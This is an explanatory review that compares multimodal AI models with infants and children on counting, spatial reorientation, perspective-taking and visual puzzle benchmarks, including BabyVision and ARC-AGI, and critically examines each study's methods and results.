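*Give the Model a Finger* (Jia, Geng and colleagues, 2026) tested how well nine models counted black dots and everyday objects in photographs. In one condition, the model just gave a number. In another, it could add a grid to the picture, enlarge parts of it, put numbered tags on it and grey out objects it had counted, much as a child points at things or moves them aside. None of these tools recognised anything for the model. The range in the table is the largest number of dots up to which a model stayed at least 80 per cent accurate without tools. The other columns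 give the percentage of exactly correct answers, first without tools and then with them.

| Model | Range | Dots (1–60) | Photos (8–80 objects) | Photos (2–10 objects) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 150 | 100 / 96 | 52 / 47 | 89 / 83 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 150 | 96 / 100 | 51 / 49 | 92 / 92 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20 | 72 / 58 | 24 / 21 | 74 / 79 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 7 | 36 / 52 | 23 / 29 | 71 / 78 |
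| Qwen3-VL-32B | 7 | 48 / 34 | 25 / 26 | 66 / 79 |
| GPT-5 mini | 7 | 48 / 28 | 12 / 8 | 67 / 61 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 6 | 52 / 32 | 11 / 12 | 62 / 53 |
| Grok 4.5 | 6 | 54 / 44 | 14 / 12 | 59 / 69 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3 | 66 / 42 | 22 / 13 | 74 / 79 |

Some of the ranges are very uncertain. Grok 4.20's could be anywhere from 3 to 20, because it was tested on only about three pictures for each number of dots. Jia and colleagues give no human scores, and they did not test the largest models from OpenAI or Anthropic.

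The tools mostly didn't help, and they made three models reliably worse at counting dots. The main reason seems to be that the models aimed poorly. GPT-5 mini's correct tags landed about 25 times as far from their targets as Gemini 3.7 Flash's did. Pointing doesn't help a child count either if the child points at the gaps between objects. When the models that could point well miscounted crowded photographs, they mostly skipped objects and seldom counted one twice. Children also lose their place more often than they double count.

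Gemini 3.7 Flash's written reasoning shows when it counted dots and when it estimated, and it was more accurate when it counted. Out of 30 pictures with 80 dots or more, it tallied the dots row by row in six and got all six right. In the other 24, it divided the picture into regions, estimated the number of dots in each and added up the estimates, and it got only eight right.

### Five-legged dogs

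When a picture shows a familiar thing with the wrong number of parts, vision language models often give the usual number. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) altered pictures of familiar things, such as by giving a dog a fifth leg or the Adidas logo a fourth stripe. Five leading models of the time answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly, but averaged 17 per cent on the altered ones, where about three quarters of their answers gave the usual number. Removing the background raised accuracy by 21 points, presumably because the subject became harder to recognise. People under time pressure scored between about 45 and 96 per cent, so some of the questions were hard for them too.

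*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) is an easier test for people and so more informative. It has 554 pairs of pictures, each with one ordinary and one altered version, and four-option questions about them. People were right on 98.9 per cent of the ordinary pictures and 97.5 per cent of the altered ones, while sixteen models averaged 91.6 and 49.5 per cent. In 77 per cent of their errors on altered pictures, the models chose the usual number, compared with about a third if they had erred at random. Missing parts misled the models more than extra ones did.

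Several remedies helped a little. A warning that pictures might be altered raised accuracy by 4.3 points, as did blurring everything except the parts to be counted. Letting four of the models reason first added 3.8 points. Alzahrani and colleagues increased the open models' attention to the relevant parts, which added 3.3 points, and they took this as a sign that the models have the visual evidence but underuse it. This is weak support, because the gain is small and comes from choosing the best of 12 settings for each model. Vo and colleagues have stronger evidence, because a probe on the models' image encoders identified the number of legs with 95 per cent accuracy.

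Tools do not reliably overcome the expectation either. When Vo and colleagues let OpenAI's o4-mini crop pictures and run code, its accuracy rose from 23 to 25 per cent, partly because it used the tools on only 30 per cent of questions. In *Seeing What Is Actually There*, Sun, Tu and colleagues (2026) supplied cropped and enlarged views themselves. These helped GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, but did little for several open models or made them worse.

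### What kind of lag is this?

A missing number sense is the least likely explanation. In one of Jia and colleagues' examples, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite counted 24 apples where there were 25, which is far more precise than an infant could be. Researchers could test this more directly by asking models which of two patterns has more dots, varying the ratio between them and controlling for area and density as Xu and Spelke did.

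Models lag partly because they process images poorly, especially cluttered scenes. The two strongest models in the table counted dots almost perfectly but were right on only about half of the crowded photographs. Models also have trouble deciding what counts as one thing. Lu, Lv and colleagues (2026) found in *PhysCount* that 40 models were much better at counting visible appearances than at working out which ones belonged together, such as an object and its reflection. Hidden parts may cause similar trouble, since the best model in The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily* counted stacked blocks correctly only 20.5 per cent of the time.

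Claude Sonnet 5's results suggest that a model's expectations about what it will see are a separate problem. It counted up to 20 dots fairly reliably and got 74 per cent of the photographs with two to ten objects right, but only 47.5 per cent of CounterCount's altered pictures, even though those came with four answer options and mostly involved small numbers. The comparison is rough because Alzahrani and colleagues had turned reasoning off. Still, a model that answers "four" for a five-legged dog is relying on knowledge that infants don't have, so its error is almost the opposite of a deficit in core knowledge.

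## Places and points of view

Disoriented toddlers in a small room use its shape to look for a hidden toy. By about age two, children know whether another person can see an object, and from about four they start to work out how it looks to that person. Multimodal models have done poorly on comparable tasks, often answering as if everyone stood where the camera is. Newer models do better, but on several spatial tests they still score 25 to 30 points below adults.

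### The rectangular room

In 1986 Ken Cheng published an experiment with rats that had learned where food was hidden in a closed rectangular box. He took each rat out, carried it around in a covered container and put it back. Diagonally opposite corners of a rectangle have the same shape, for example with a long wall on the left and a short wall on the right. The rats searched mostly in the correct corner and the one opposite it, without reliably preferring the correct one, even though the corners had different patterns and smells.

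Hermer and Spelke (1996), in *Modularity and development*, gave a similar test to 16 children aged 18 to 24 months. The room measured about 1.2 by 1.9 metres and had white cloth walls. A parent hid a toy in one corner, covered the child's eyes and turned the child round at least four times. In one condition, a short wall was bright blue, which distinguished the correct corner from the opposite one. The table shows where the children and 16 adults looked first on three trials each.

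| | Correct corner | Opposite corner | Other two corners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toddlers, all walls white | 19 | 19 | 10 |
| Toddlers, one wall blue | 15 | 25 | 8 |
| Adults, all walls white | 26 | 21 | 1 |
| Adults, one wall blue | 46 | 2 | 0 |

The toddlers used the room's shape but not the blue wall, and they didn't improve with practice. Using a toy truck and a toy bear as landmarks didn't help another group, even right after the children had played with them. Adults used both the shape and the wall, though they were mostly unaware of using the shape. Of 12 adults asked how they had searched the white room, only one mentioned its shape without prompting. This fits Spelke's view that core knowledge works without awareness.

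### Is there a geometric module?

Hermer and Spelke attributed the results to a geometric module, a separate mental process that can use only the layout of surfaces to find an animal's bearings. This could be useful in nature, where snow and new scents change the look and smell of a place but seldom its shape. Inattention is an unlikely explanation, because the toddlers had to notice which walls were longer and which side they were on. Children of that age also use colour to find their way when they aren't disoriented.

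Later experiments count against the strict version of this theory. *The Developmental Trajectories of Children's Reorientation to Global and Local Properties* describes a study in which children used a coloured wall to reorient in a room of about 2.4 by 3.7 metres. Nardini (2008) found that even 18- to 24-month-olds use wall colour if the design does not favour geometry. In *Distinct and combined responses to environmental geometry and features*, nine rats tended to prefer the correct corner to its opposite (p = 0.05), which suggests they combined shape with other features. Defenders of the module now add a second process that links landmarks to locations, which explains more of the results but makes the theory harder to refute.

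The evidence that children use the layout of surfaces is much stronger. *Spontaneous Reorientation Is Guided by Perceived Surface Distance, Not by Image Matching* reports that three-year-olds could reorient in a room whose sides were in the ratio 8:9. They searched the two geometrically correct corners on 66 per cent of trials, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. Newcombe, Duval and colleagues, in *Getting Our Bearings*, note that researchers widely agree that people and animals can use geometry, but agree less about landmarks. Dillon (2026), in *Geometry*, likewise describes toddlers as reorienting by the distances and directions of surfaces. Machines can be tested fairly for this knowledge whether or not it belongs to a separate module.

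### What someone sees and how it looks

Psychologists distinguish two levels of perspective-taking. Level 1 is knowing whether another person can see something, and Level 2 is knowing how it looks to them. If two people sit on opposite sides of a table with a card between them, both see the card, but one may see a 6 and the other a 9.

*Beyond Recognition* (2025) cites a study of Level 1 perspective-taking in 24-month-olds. According to *Failures in Perspective-taking of Multimodal AI Systems* (2024), children first succeed on some simple Level 2 tasks at around four and keep improving into middle childhood and even young adulthood. Adults take longer to answer Level 2 questions as the angle between their viewpoint and the other person's widens. This does not happen with Level 1 questions, so adults probably answer Level 2 questions by imagining a rotation.

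Piaget's three-mountains task is a hard test of Level 2. A child looks at a model of three mountains and has to say how it would look from another position. Young children often describe their own view instead, which Piaget called egocentrism. The task also requires tracking how several objects relate to each other, so a child who fails it may still pass a simpler Level 2 test. Since Level 2 develops well after infancy, an AI model's failure at Level 2 is only weak evidence that it lacks core knowledge.

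### Learning a layout from video

VSI-Bench and SPACE, two benchmarks of spatial skill in AI models, test whether a model can work out the layout of a place from a video, but neither includes the reorientation task.

*Does Spatial Cognition Emerge in Frontier Models?* (Ramakrishnan, Wijmans and colleagues, 2024) bases the 15 tasks in SPACE on research with animals and people. In five of them, the model watches a walk through a simulated environment and then has to judge directions or distances between landmarks, pick the correct map, retrace the route or find a shortcut. The shortcut task derives from experiments with rats and is informative because an animal that had only memorised its route could not take a shortcut.

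With first-person views, people answered 83 per cent of direction questions, 83 per cent of distance questions and 97 per cent of map questions correctly. GPT-4o had the best average of the three models tested this way, but scored 32, 37 and 33 per cent, where guessing would give 25. It also scored under 7 out of 100 on both retracing routes and finding shortcuts, on a measure that rewards short paths to the goal.

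Poor image processing only partly explains these results. When Ramakrishnan and colleagues presented the walk as a series of small maps made of text characters, Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked the correct map 52 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for people. On directions it scored 29 per cent, while people scored 67. Text helped more on the ten smaller tasks, such as mental rotation, where GPT-4o averaged 40 per cent with pictures and 65 per cent with text, though some of the text versions were easier. The researchers concluded that models fall short of the spatial intelligence of animals, but they tested only people and models, not animals.

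*Thinking in Space* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) introduced VSI-Bench, a set of over 5,000 questions about 288 videos of real interiors. Some of its eight tasks are multiple choice, such as which object is nearest to the stove or which way to turn on a route. Others require a number, such as the size of a room, and the score is the share of ten error limits, from 50 per cent down to 5, that the answer meets. If the true distance is 4 metres, an answer of 3.5 is off by 12.5 per cent, so it meets eight of the ten limits and scores 80 per cent.

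People averaged 79 per cent on a subset of 400 questions, 33 points more than the best model, Gemini 1.5 Pro. They scored between 94 and 100 per cent on questions about layout and the order in which things appeared. The gap was much smaller for estimates of size and distance in metres, which people also find hard.

### Answering from the camera's position

Yang and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5 Pro to explain 163 of its wrong answers, and attributed about 71 per cent of them to faulty spatial reasoning. A model's explanation may not describe how it reached its answer, but some mistakes are easy to recognise. In one video, the camera pans right from a bed to a window. The model said that someone who had walked from the door to the bed must turn right to face the window, but they would have to turn left.

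In *Egocentric Bias in Vision-Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested directly for this error. Each photograph shows a toy monkey behind an upright card printed with characters such as "81". The model is given four options, including the camera's view, and has to choose the one that shows what the monkey sees. The 103 models averaged 9 per cent correct, compared with 25 per cent for guessing, and 76 per cent of all their answers gave the camera's view. The same bias may explain the low perspective-taking scores on CoreCognition.

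The photographs do not quite match the expected answers, however. To be marked correct, the model has to rotate the characters 180 degrees, so that "d" becomes "p". Someone across a table would see "p" if the card were lying flat. A monkey behind an upright card would see the blank back, or the mirror image "b" if the ink showed through. Some of the errors may therefore come from a confusing question.

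Wang and colleagues also tested 24 of the models on each part of the task separately. These models were right 90 per cent of the time about whether the monkey's view differed from the camera's, but only 26 per cent of the time when they just had to rotate the characters. On the full task they scored 10 per cent. Since 26 per cent is hardly better than guessing, most of the models had little ability to rotate the characters, which weakens the researchers' conclusion that models have both abilities but fail to combine them. Qwen2.5-VL-72B is better evidence for that conclusion, because it scored 50.5 per cent on rotation and made no errors about whether the views differed, yet scored only 34 per cent on the full task.

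In *Visuospatial Perspective Taking in Multimodal Language Models*, Prunty, Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied the angle between the viewer's orientation and that of a person in a picture. The pictures show the person in a room from above, with a number or letter on the floor and an arrow marking the person's line of sight. At 0 degrees the person shares the viewer's orientation, and at 180 degrees faces the opposite way. The table gives the percentage accuracy of two OpenAI models, of which only o4-mini reasons before answering.

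| Question | Model | 0–45° | 45–90° | 90–135° | 135–180° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can the person see the symbol? (Level 1) | GPT-4o-mini | 40 | 60 | 68 | 74 |
| | o4-mini | 99 | 81 | 83 | 98 |
| What symbol does the person see? (Level 2) | GPT-4o-mini | 82 | 51 | 21 | 7 |
| | o4-mini | 45 | 28 | 32 | 57 |
| What symbol is on the person's left, or right? (Level 2) | GPT-4o-mini | 75 | 36 | 12 | 2 |
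| | o4-mini | 80 | 47 | 25 | 28 |

On the Level 2 questions, GPT-4o-mini mostly reported what was visible from the camera, which was correct when the person's viewpoint matched the camera's and almost never correct when the two were opposite. On the simpler Level 2 question, o4-mini did best when the person faced the same way as the camera or directly opposite. It may have been using a rule such as "flip everything if the person faces me", which fails at the angles in between. It could also have misread where the person was looking, since models had trouble with figures facing a corner, and o4-mini's Level 1 scores dip at the same angles.

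Level 1 was much easier than Level 2 for o4-mini, as it is for children. This counts against the strict core knowledge prediction that the shortfall should be larger on the skill children develop first.

The same team also tested perspective-taking in conversation. A "director" on the far side of a grid of objects tells the model which one to select, and some compartments have backs that block his view. Models had particular trouble when he described an object as leftmost or rightmost from his own point of view. They were more accurate when the grid was made of text characters, but the pattern of errors was similar, so misreading the picture cannot explain all of the errors.

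### Thinking in words or drawing a map

Asking Gemini 1.5 Pro to think step by step lowered its average score on VSI-Bench by about 4 per cent, although the same prompt helped slightly on a general video test. Its scores fell most on estimating object and room size.

Drawing a map worked better. When Yang and colleagues had the model place the objects on a 10-by-10 grid before answering, its accuracy on comparing distances rose from 46 to 56 per cent. When the map showed the true positions, accuracy reached 66 per cent on the same grid and 78 per cent on a finer one. But all these scores are even numbers, which suggests that there were only 50 questions. If so, the model's own map added only five correct answers. The distances on its maps were fairly accurate for neighbouring objects (64 per cent) but much less so for objects far apart. Yang and colleagues concluded that the model had represented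 parts of the room without joining them into a whole.

Verbal reasoning may be more useful after suitable training. *EgoMind* (2026) trains models to reason about space in words and reports gains on VSI-Bench, though some of them could come from practice on spatial questions. Drawing is not always better than answering in words. In *Show, Don't Tell* (2026), GPT-5.4 scored 61.0 per cent by answering in words, while the image generator GPT Image 2 scored 54.5 per cent by drawing its answers, though the use of different models means the comparison does not isolate the effect of drawing. The paper identifies changes of viewpoint as the main difficulty for both kinds of answer.

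### Which gaps have closed?

The clearest improvement is in GPT-5's score on CoreCognition's perspective-taking questions, while progress on other tests has been slower. *On the Generalization Capacities of MLLMs for Spatial Intelligence* (2026) gives newer scores for VSI-Bench, and *Limits of Spatial Imagery Reasoning in Frontier LLM Models* (2026) gives them for a task that requires imagining objects in space. *Spatial-TTT* (2026) covers MindCube, which tests whether models can combine several views of a scene. Scores in the table are percentages.

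| Test | People | Earlier model | Newer model | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 79 (subset) | 45.4 (Gemini 1.5 Pro) | 52.7 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 26 |
| Spatial imagery task | 79.2 | 36.3 (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 50.0 (GPT-5.2) | 29.2 |
| *Show, Don't Tell* | 87.8 | – | 61.0 (GPT-5.4) | 26.8 |
| MindCube | 94.5 | – | 63.9 (Gemini 3 Pro) | 30.6 |

Targeted training can make up for a model's small size on a particular test. *Spatial-TTT* reports that a model with 2 billion parameters beat GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro on VSI-Bench. Such gains may be narrow, since *Show, Don't Tell* found that specialised models improve on some spatial skills without becoming generally competent.

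Choosing where to look helps some models. *ESI-Bench* (2026) compares models that receive a fixed set of views with models that choose their own. On questions about how objects are arranged, GPT-5 improved from 39 to 55 per cent when it could choose, but Gemini 3.1 improved by less than 2 points. People who chose their own views scored 84 per cent.

In *Ropedia Xperience 2* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, a more recent model, correctly answered over 90 per cent of the questions about depth, height and relative position, but only 27 per cent of those about distance. Its overall score was 71.8 per cent, compared with 65.8 for GPT-5 and 74.2 for the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. The results come from 500 questions about just 20 scenes. There was no human baseline, so the scores don't measure how far the model still is from human performance.

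## Picture puzzles that young children solve

BabyVision is a set of 388 picture puzzles, such as following tangled lines, finding two identical figures or choosing the missing piece of a pattern. In January 2026 the best AI model solved half of them, while adults solved 94 per cent. By July, models that could run computer code scored up to 90 per cent. The puzzles are far too hard for infants, so neither result is strong evidence about core knowledge. But the puzzles can help test whether models lag on visual tasks because they lose detail when they turn pictures into words.

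### The puzzles

In *Baby Vision*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) tried to test visual skills with as little language as possible. They chose 22 types of puzzle based on textbooks for children under 12 and standard tests of visual development, then collected about 4,000 similar pictures from the internet. Annotators discarded pictures that required much reading or cultural knowledge. For each remaining picture, they wrote a question, an answer and a worked solution, and two experts working independently had to agree on the answer.

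Only 135 of the questions are multiple choice, and the rest require the model to supply an answer. If the multiple-choice questions have three or four options, guessing would score roughly 10 per cent overall. Sixteen adults, all with university degrees, completed the full set, and each model attempted it three times. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Category | People | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
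|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine discrimination (such as matching a figure to its shadow) | 92.3 | 53.7 | 27.3 | 14.3 |
| Tracking (such as mazes and tangled lines) | 94.6 | 43.4 | 34.9 | 13.7 |
| Spatial perception (such as folded paper and stacked blocks) | 94.7 | 46.2 | 35.2 | 12.8 |
| Patterns (such as rotations and overlays) | 97.8 | 53.9 | 54.9 | 17.0 |
| All | 94.1 | 49.7 | 34.4 | 14.2 |

In Chen and colleagues' table, Gemini's totals for fine discrimination and spatial perception seem to be swapped, because Gemini's scores on the individual puzzle types match the totals only if the two are switched. With that correction, Gemini was furthest behind people on tracking and spatial perception. It connected lines to their ends correctly 13 per cent of the time, compared with 89.5 per cent for people, and it did poorly at counting stacked blocks, on which people made no errors. But it got 83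 per cent on another type of line puzzle, so it could trace some lines. Each puzzle type has only about 10 to 35 questions, so the scores for individual types are imprecise.

### The comparison with children

Chen and colleagues also gave 20 of the questions to 80 children from one school, 20 each at ages 3, 6, 10 and 12. Most models scored well below the average three-year-old. Only Gemini 3 Pro consistently scored above the three-year-olds, and it was about 20 points behind the six-year-olds.

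These results contradict the paper's claim that even three-year-olds solve such puzzles effortlessly, because the three-year-olds did worse than a model that fails half of the full set. Their scores may also depend as much on attention as on vision. They had 45 minutes for the test, and children that young can't read the questions, so they needed someone to explain each task.

The gap of 20 points is only a rough estimate. Each of the 20 questions is worth 5 points, and the standard error of a score near 50 per cent is about 11 points. The comparison is somewhat more reliable than this suggests because the children and the models answered the same questions. But a different choice of 20 puzzles could still raise or lower a model's equivalent child age by a year or more.

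A more basic problem is that schoolbook puzzles don't test what infants can do. Chen and colleagues justify the benchmark partly by citing research on infants, including Baillargeon's work on hidden objects and Spelke's theory. But an infant who had every core system would fail nearly all of BabyVision, because the puzzles require following instructions and, in some cases, imagining how a flat shape folds into a cube. Even the adults scored only 78 per cent on the cube puzzles. The line puzzles are perhaps most similar to something infants can do, which is to see a partly hidden rod as one object, but infants rely on the rod's movement, and BabyVision's pictures are still.

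### Do models lose the picture in words?

Chen and colleagues blame the models' failures on what they call the verbalization bottleneck. They argue that a multimodal model translates a picture into language before reasoning about it, and so loses whatever is hard to put into words, such as the exact curve of an edge. In one puzzle, tangled lines lead from a plastic cup, a newspaper and an apple core to three coloured bins. Gemini 3 Pro described the route of each line in words, took a wrong turn where lines crossed, and put the cup and the apple core in each other's bins.

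People can lose visual detail in a similar way. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, cite evidence that describing a face in words makes it harder to recognise later. They think models should use language to communicate but not as their internal representation. They point to several tasks on which models that reason in images or lists of numbers do better than models that reason in words. People would find reasoning in images or numbers harder to check, which matters for oversight.

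The hypothesis is less clear than it sounds, because a multimodal model can process a picture without describing it. An image encoder converts the picture into lists of numbers, which the language network receives together with the question. These lists can contain detail that no sentence would. A model could lose this detail in the encoder, fail to use it in the language network, or lose it when writing out its reasoning. Only the last of these would literally be a problem of putting things into words. For the altered animal pictures that Vo and colleagues used, the encoder captured the number of legs almost perfectly, so the models must have gone wrong at a later step.

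Chen and colleagues report results for two versions of the open model Qwen3-VL-235B. The ordinary version scored 19.5 per cent and the version that reasons at length scored 22.2. All of this gain came from fine discrimination, where the score rose from 16.4 to 23.3 per cent. The gain is small, but it counts against the hypothesis that words are the obstacle, because reasoning in words should then help least with puzzles that depend on fine detail.

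Chen and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3-VL-8B, on 1,400 similar puzzles by reinforcement learning. The model tried each puzzle ten times, and training strengthened the reasoning that led to correct answers. Its overall score on BabyVision rose from 13.1 to 17.9 per cent. It improved by about 6 points in each of three categories but got 1.2 points worse in the fourth, tracking. Chen and colleagues say this is because tracking is the hardest skill to put into words, so longer verbal reasoning helps it least.

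That explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. A drop of 1.2 points is about one question. This kind of training also needs some correct answers to reinforce, and the model solved no puzzles of one line-tracing type before or after training. Its largest gain, from 23 to 45 per cent, was on completing two-dimensional patterns, which seems to require the kind of direct shape comparison that Chen and colleagues say language handles badly.

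### Answering by drawing

Chen and colleagues adapted 280 of the puzzles into BabyVision-Gen, which tests whether models can solve them by drawing the answer instead of putting it into words. An image generator marks the solution on the picture, for example by circling an option or tracing a path. Another model grades the result by comparing it with a correct drawing, and its grades matched human grades 96 per cent of the time.

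Google's Nano Banana Pro did best, with 18.3 per cent. OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5 scored 9.8 per cent and Alibaba's Qwen-Image-Edit 4.8 per cent. All three generators did worst on tracking, the category where drawing should help most if words hold models back. Nano Banana Pro scored 6.7 per cent on it, and none of the three solved a maze or connected a line correctly. Chen and colleagues nevertheless write in their introduction that image and video generators show promising gains on tracking.

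These results do not refute the hypothesis either. The generators are different systems from the models that answered in words. BabyVision-Gen is also stricter, because a drawn path must follow the whole correct route, while a written answer often only has to name the right end point. A generator may also identify the route but fail to draw a clean line along it. A better test would have the same model answer the same puzzles in words and in drawings, graded by the same standard.

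### From half to nine tenths in six months

In July, the Chinese company Moonshot AI published new BabyVision scores for models that could write and run Python code (Kimi, 2026). Claude Fable 5 scored 90.5 per cent, GPT-5.6 Sol 88.9 and Moonshot's own Kimi K3 85.7. The gap between the best model and adults had shrunk from 44 points to less than 4 in about six months. Claude Opus rose from 14.2 per cent in version 4.5 to 81.2 in version 4.8.

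Some of this improvement comes from the code. A model can use Python to enlarge part of a picture or compare two shapes pixel by pixel, and it can solve a maze with a short program even if it cannot follow a line by eye as a child can. Kimi reports scores without Python for ZeroBench, another difficult image test, but not for BabyVision. Python raised five models' ZeroBench scores from 17–23 per cent to 34–46 per cent. If it helped as much on BabyVision, the models' unaided vision improved much less than the reported scores suggest.

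Large gains from code would be consistent with the verbalization bottleneck, since code lets a model work on the picture without describing it. They would be equally consistent with a weak image encoder, since code can enlarge small details and make them easier to encode. Comparing each model's scores with and without Python on every type of puzzle would help separate the two explanations, especially if the tool could only crop and enlarge.

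Newer models may also have become better at these puzzles without tools. Alibaba Cloud lists scores of 43.3 and 52.3 per cent for its model Qwen3.5. Even the lower score is nearly double Qwen3-VL's 22.2 per cent, but Qwen3.5 could have used tools for either one. Understanding AI's *Anthropic has caught up to OpenAI in image understanding* also reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 were strong on images in a commentator's own tests, but Google's Gemini models were not.

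Two other things could have inflated the July scores. Chen and colleagues released the puzzles and answers publicly, so later models may have trained on them. Some of Moonshot's staff helped create BabyVision, which gave the company an interest in the results. However, the company's table puts two competitors ahead of Kimi K3.

### Humanity's Sixth Sense

A newer benchmark shows much larger gaps. Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) presents the benchmark, which the company built with Scale AI. Its 522 questions, based on 288 images and 234 video clips, are about things a scene implies but does not show directly, such as what happened just before a photograph was taken or whether an object would fit in a space. Answers are open-ended and must satisfy every point of a marking scheme written by people.

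The models that did so well on BabyVision did badly here. Scores in the table are percentages, and the people took BabyVision without Python.

| | BabyVision, with Python | Humanity's Sixth Sense |
|---|---|---|
| People | 94.1 | 93.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 53.6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 90.5 | 34.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.9 | 30.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 85.7 | 25.5 |

GPT-6 Astra, the best model in October, scored 40 points below people, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 63 points below them. Astra's gap was widest on social understanding, where it scored 46 per cent and people scored 89. But GPT-5 had slightly outscored adults on CoreCognition's questions about intentions. Choosing among written options may be much easier for a model than working out unaided what people in a scene are doing.

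Many of the questions require knowledge that a small child would not have. One asks whether the people around an aircraft are visitors or crew, and the clue is that its access panels are open. Another asks whether a cage around an engine's shaft turns with it. Elorian describes the underlying ability as developing gradually through childhood. The benchmark therefore tests everyday adult understanding, and a low score does not imply a deficit in core knowledge.

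Strict marking may account for part of the gap. When asked where a traveller in a painting had entered the frame, three leading models answered "the lower-left side" every time, but the correct answer was the bottom edge. Elorian also develops visual AI models, so it stands to gain from evidence that existing ones perform poorly on visual tasks. The same three models got all six of its published examples wrong on every attempt, so those examples are a poor guide to the typical question.

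### Do models make children's mistakes?

Two test-takers can get the same score by failing different questions, so comparing their errors is a better way to tell whether they solve problems the same way. *LEVANTE-bench* (Tan, Cardinal and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison with data from 1,547 children aged 5 to 12 in Colombia, Canada and Germany, far more than the 80 children in BabyVision. The benchmark covers six multiple-choice tasks: mathematics, vocabulary, sentence understanding, theory of mind, mental rotation and matrix reasoning (finding the missing picture in a three-by-three pattern).

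The children did not all see the same questions, because the tests adapted to their ability. Tan and colleagues therefore used a statistical model that gives each child an ability θ and each question a difficulty δ. In its basic form, the probability of a correct answer is

e^(θ − δ) / (1 + e^(θ − δ)).

A child whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50 per cent chance of answering it correctly, and one whose ability is a point higher has a 73 per cent chance. The researchers also adjusted for guessing. These estimates let them compare 22 AI models with children on questions that many of the children had never seen.

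Models did well on language and mathematics and poorly on matrix reasoning. Every model, including GPT-5.3 and Gemini 3 Flash, scored close to chance on mental rotation, which requires telling a rotated shape from its mirror image. The tasks that were hard for children were also hard for larger models, but within a task, the difficulty of each question for models matched its difficulty for children only weakly. For example, flat shapes were easier than solid ones for children to rotate, but harder for models. Tan and colleagues limited the length of the models' answers, which may have cut some reasoning short.

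Tan and colleagues compared errors using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when a model chooses each option as often as children do and grows as their choices differ. Suppose that 70 per cent of children choose the right answer, 20 per cent choose one wrong answer and 5 per cent choose each of the other two. If a model is also right 70 per cent of the time, but chooses one of those last two answers 20 per cent of the time and each of the other wrong answers 5 per cent of the time, the divergence is about 0.21.

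On mathematics, sentence understanding and theory of mind, the smallest models' choices were most like those of less able children, and larger models' choices were most like those of more able children. More able children and larger models are both usually right, which by itself makes their choices similar, so this pattern is not enough to show that models develop as children do. Comparing only the wrong answers would show whether models and children also make the same mistakes.

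The measure also penalises consistency heavily. If a model never picks an option in its ten or more attempts, Tan and colleagues set the probability that it would at one in a trillion. When 5 per cent of children pick that option, that option alone adds about 1.2 to the divergence, roughly six times the total in the example above. A model can therefore look unlike children mainly because it gives the same answer every time. Conversely, divergence on mental rotation was low for children of all abilities, but the models' choices there were close to random, so the low divergence doesn't show that they rotate shapes as children do.

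## ARC-AGI: puzzles built only on core knowledge

ARC-AGI is a series of three tests of abstract puzzles, which its designers intended to require only the knowledge that small children have. For years people solved most of the puzzles and AI models failed most of them, but by November 2026 the best models scored over 95 per cent on all three tests. Some weaknesses that the designers had forecast would last disappeared within months. It is unclear whether the models now have core knowledge, because they can turn each puzzle into symbols and work out its rules in writing.

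### Why Chollet allowed only core knowledge

The AI researcher François Chollet introduced the first version, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system turns its prior knowledge and experience into skill at new tasks. He objected to judging a machine's intelligence by its skill at a task, because developers can produce that skill by supplying enough training data or building in knowledge. A program that beats everyone at Go, for example, may be unable to learn anything else.

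A test of how fast people learn has to account for what they already know. If two students take a French exam and one grew up in Paris, their marks are poor evidence of who learns faster. Chollet therefore made every puzzle new, gave only a few examples of each, and required only core knowledge, which he assumed all people share.

*Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026) traces Chollet's list of "priors", the knowledge the test assumes, to Spelke and Kinzler. The four priors are objects, goals, number and counting, and basic geometry and topology, such as symmetry or the difference between inside and outside. They match infant knowledge only loosely, since the number prior covers counting and small sums, which infants cannot do. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) claims only that children typically acquire the priors before age four.

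ARC-AGI assumes core knowledge but does not measure it separately. A machine may fail a puzzle because it lacks the concept of an object, or because it has the concept but cannot work out the rule. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023) makes the related criticism that some of the puzzles are hard even for people, so low scores could hide progress on core knowledge.

### A worked example

Each puzzle in the first two versions gives two or more pairs of grids, typically three, in which some rule turns the input into the output. The test-taker then sees a new input and has two attempts at producing its output. The grids have up to 30 rows and 30 columns, and each cell has one of ten colours. People see the colours, while language models usually receive the grid as numbers. Here is an invented puzzle, smaller than most, in the form a model would get:

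```
             Input         Output

Example 1    0 3 3 0 0     0 0 0 0 0
             0 3 0 0 0     0 0 0 0 0
             0 0 0 0 2     0 3 3 0 2
             0 0 0 0 0     0 3 0 0 0
             5 5 5 5 5     5 5 5 5 5

Example 2    0 0 0 0 5     0 0 0 0 5
             8 0 0 0 5     8 0 0 0 5
             0 0 0 0 5     0 0 0 0 5
             4 4 0 0 5     0 0 4 4 5
             0 0 0 0 5     0 0 0 0 5

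Test         5 5 5 5 5     ?
             0 0 0 0 0
             0 7 0 0 0
             0 0 0 6 6
             0 0 0 6 6
```

In both examples, the larger object moves to a grey line (5) and stops there. In the first, the green shape (3) drops to the line and the red cell (2) stays put. In the second, a yellow bar (4) moves sideways to a line on the right, so neither the colour nor the downward direction in the first example matters. In the test grid, the magenta square (6) should therefore rise two rows, and the orange cell (7) should stay where it is.

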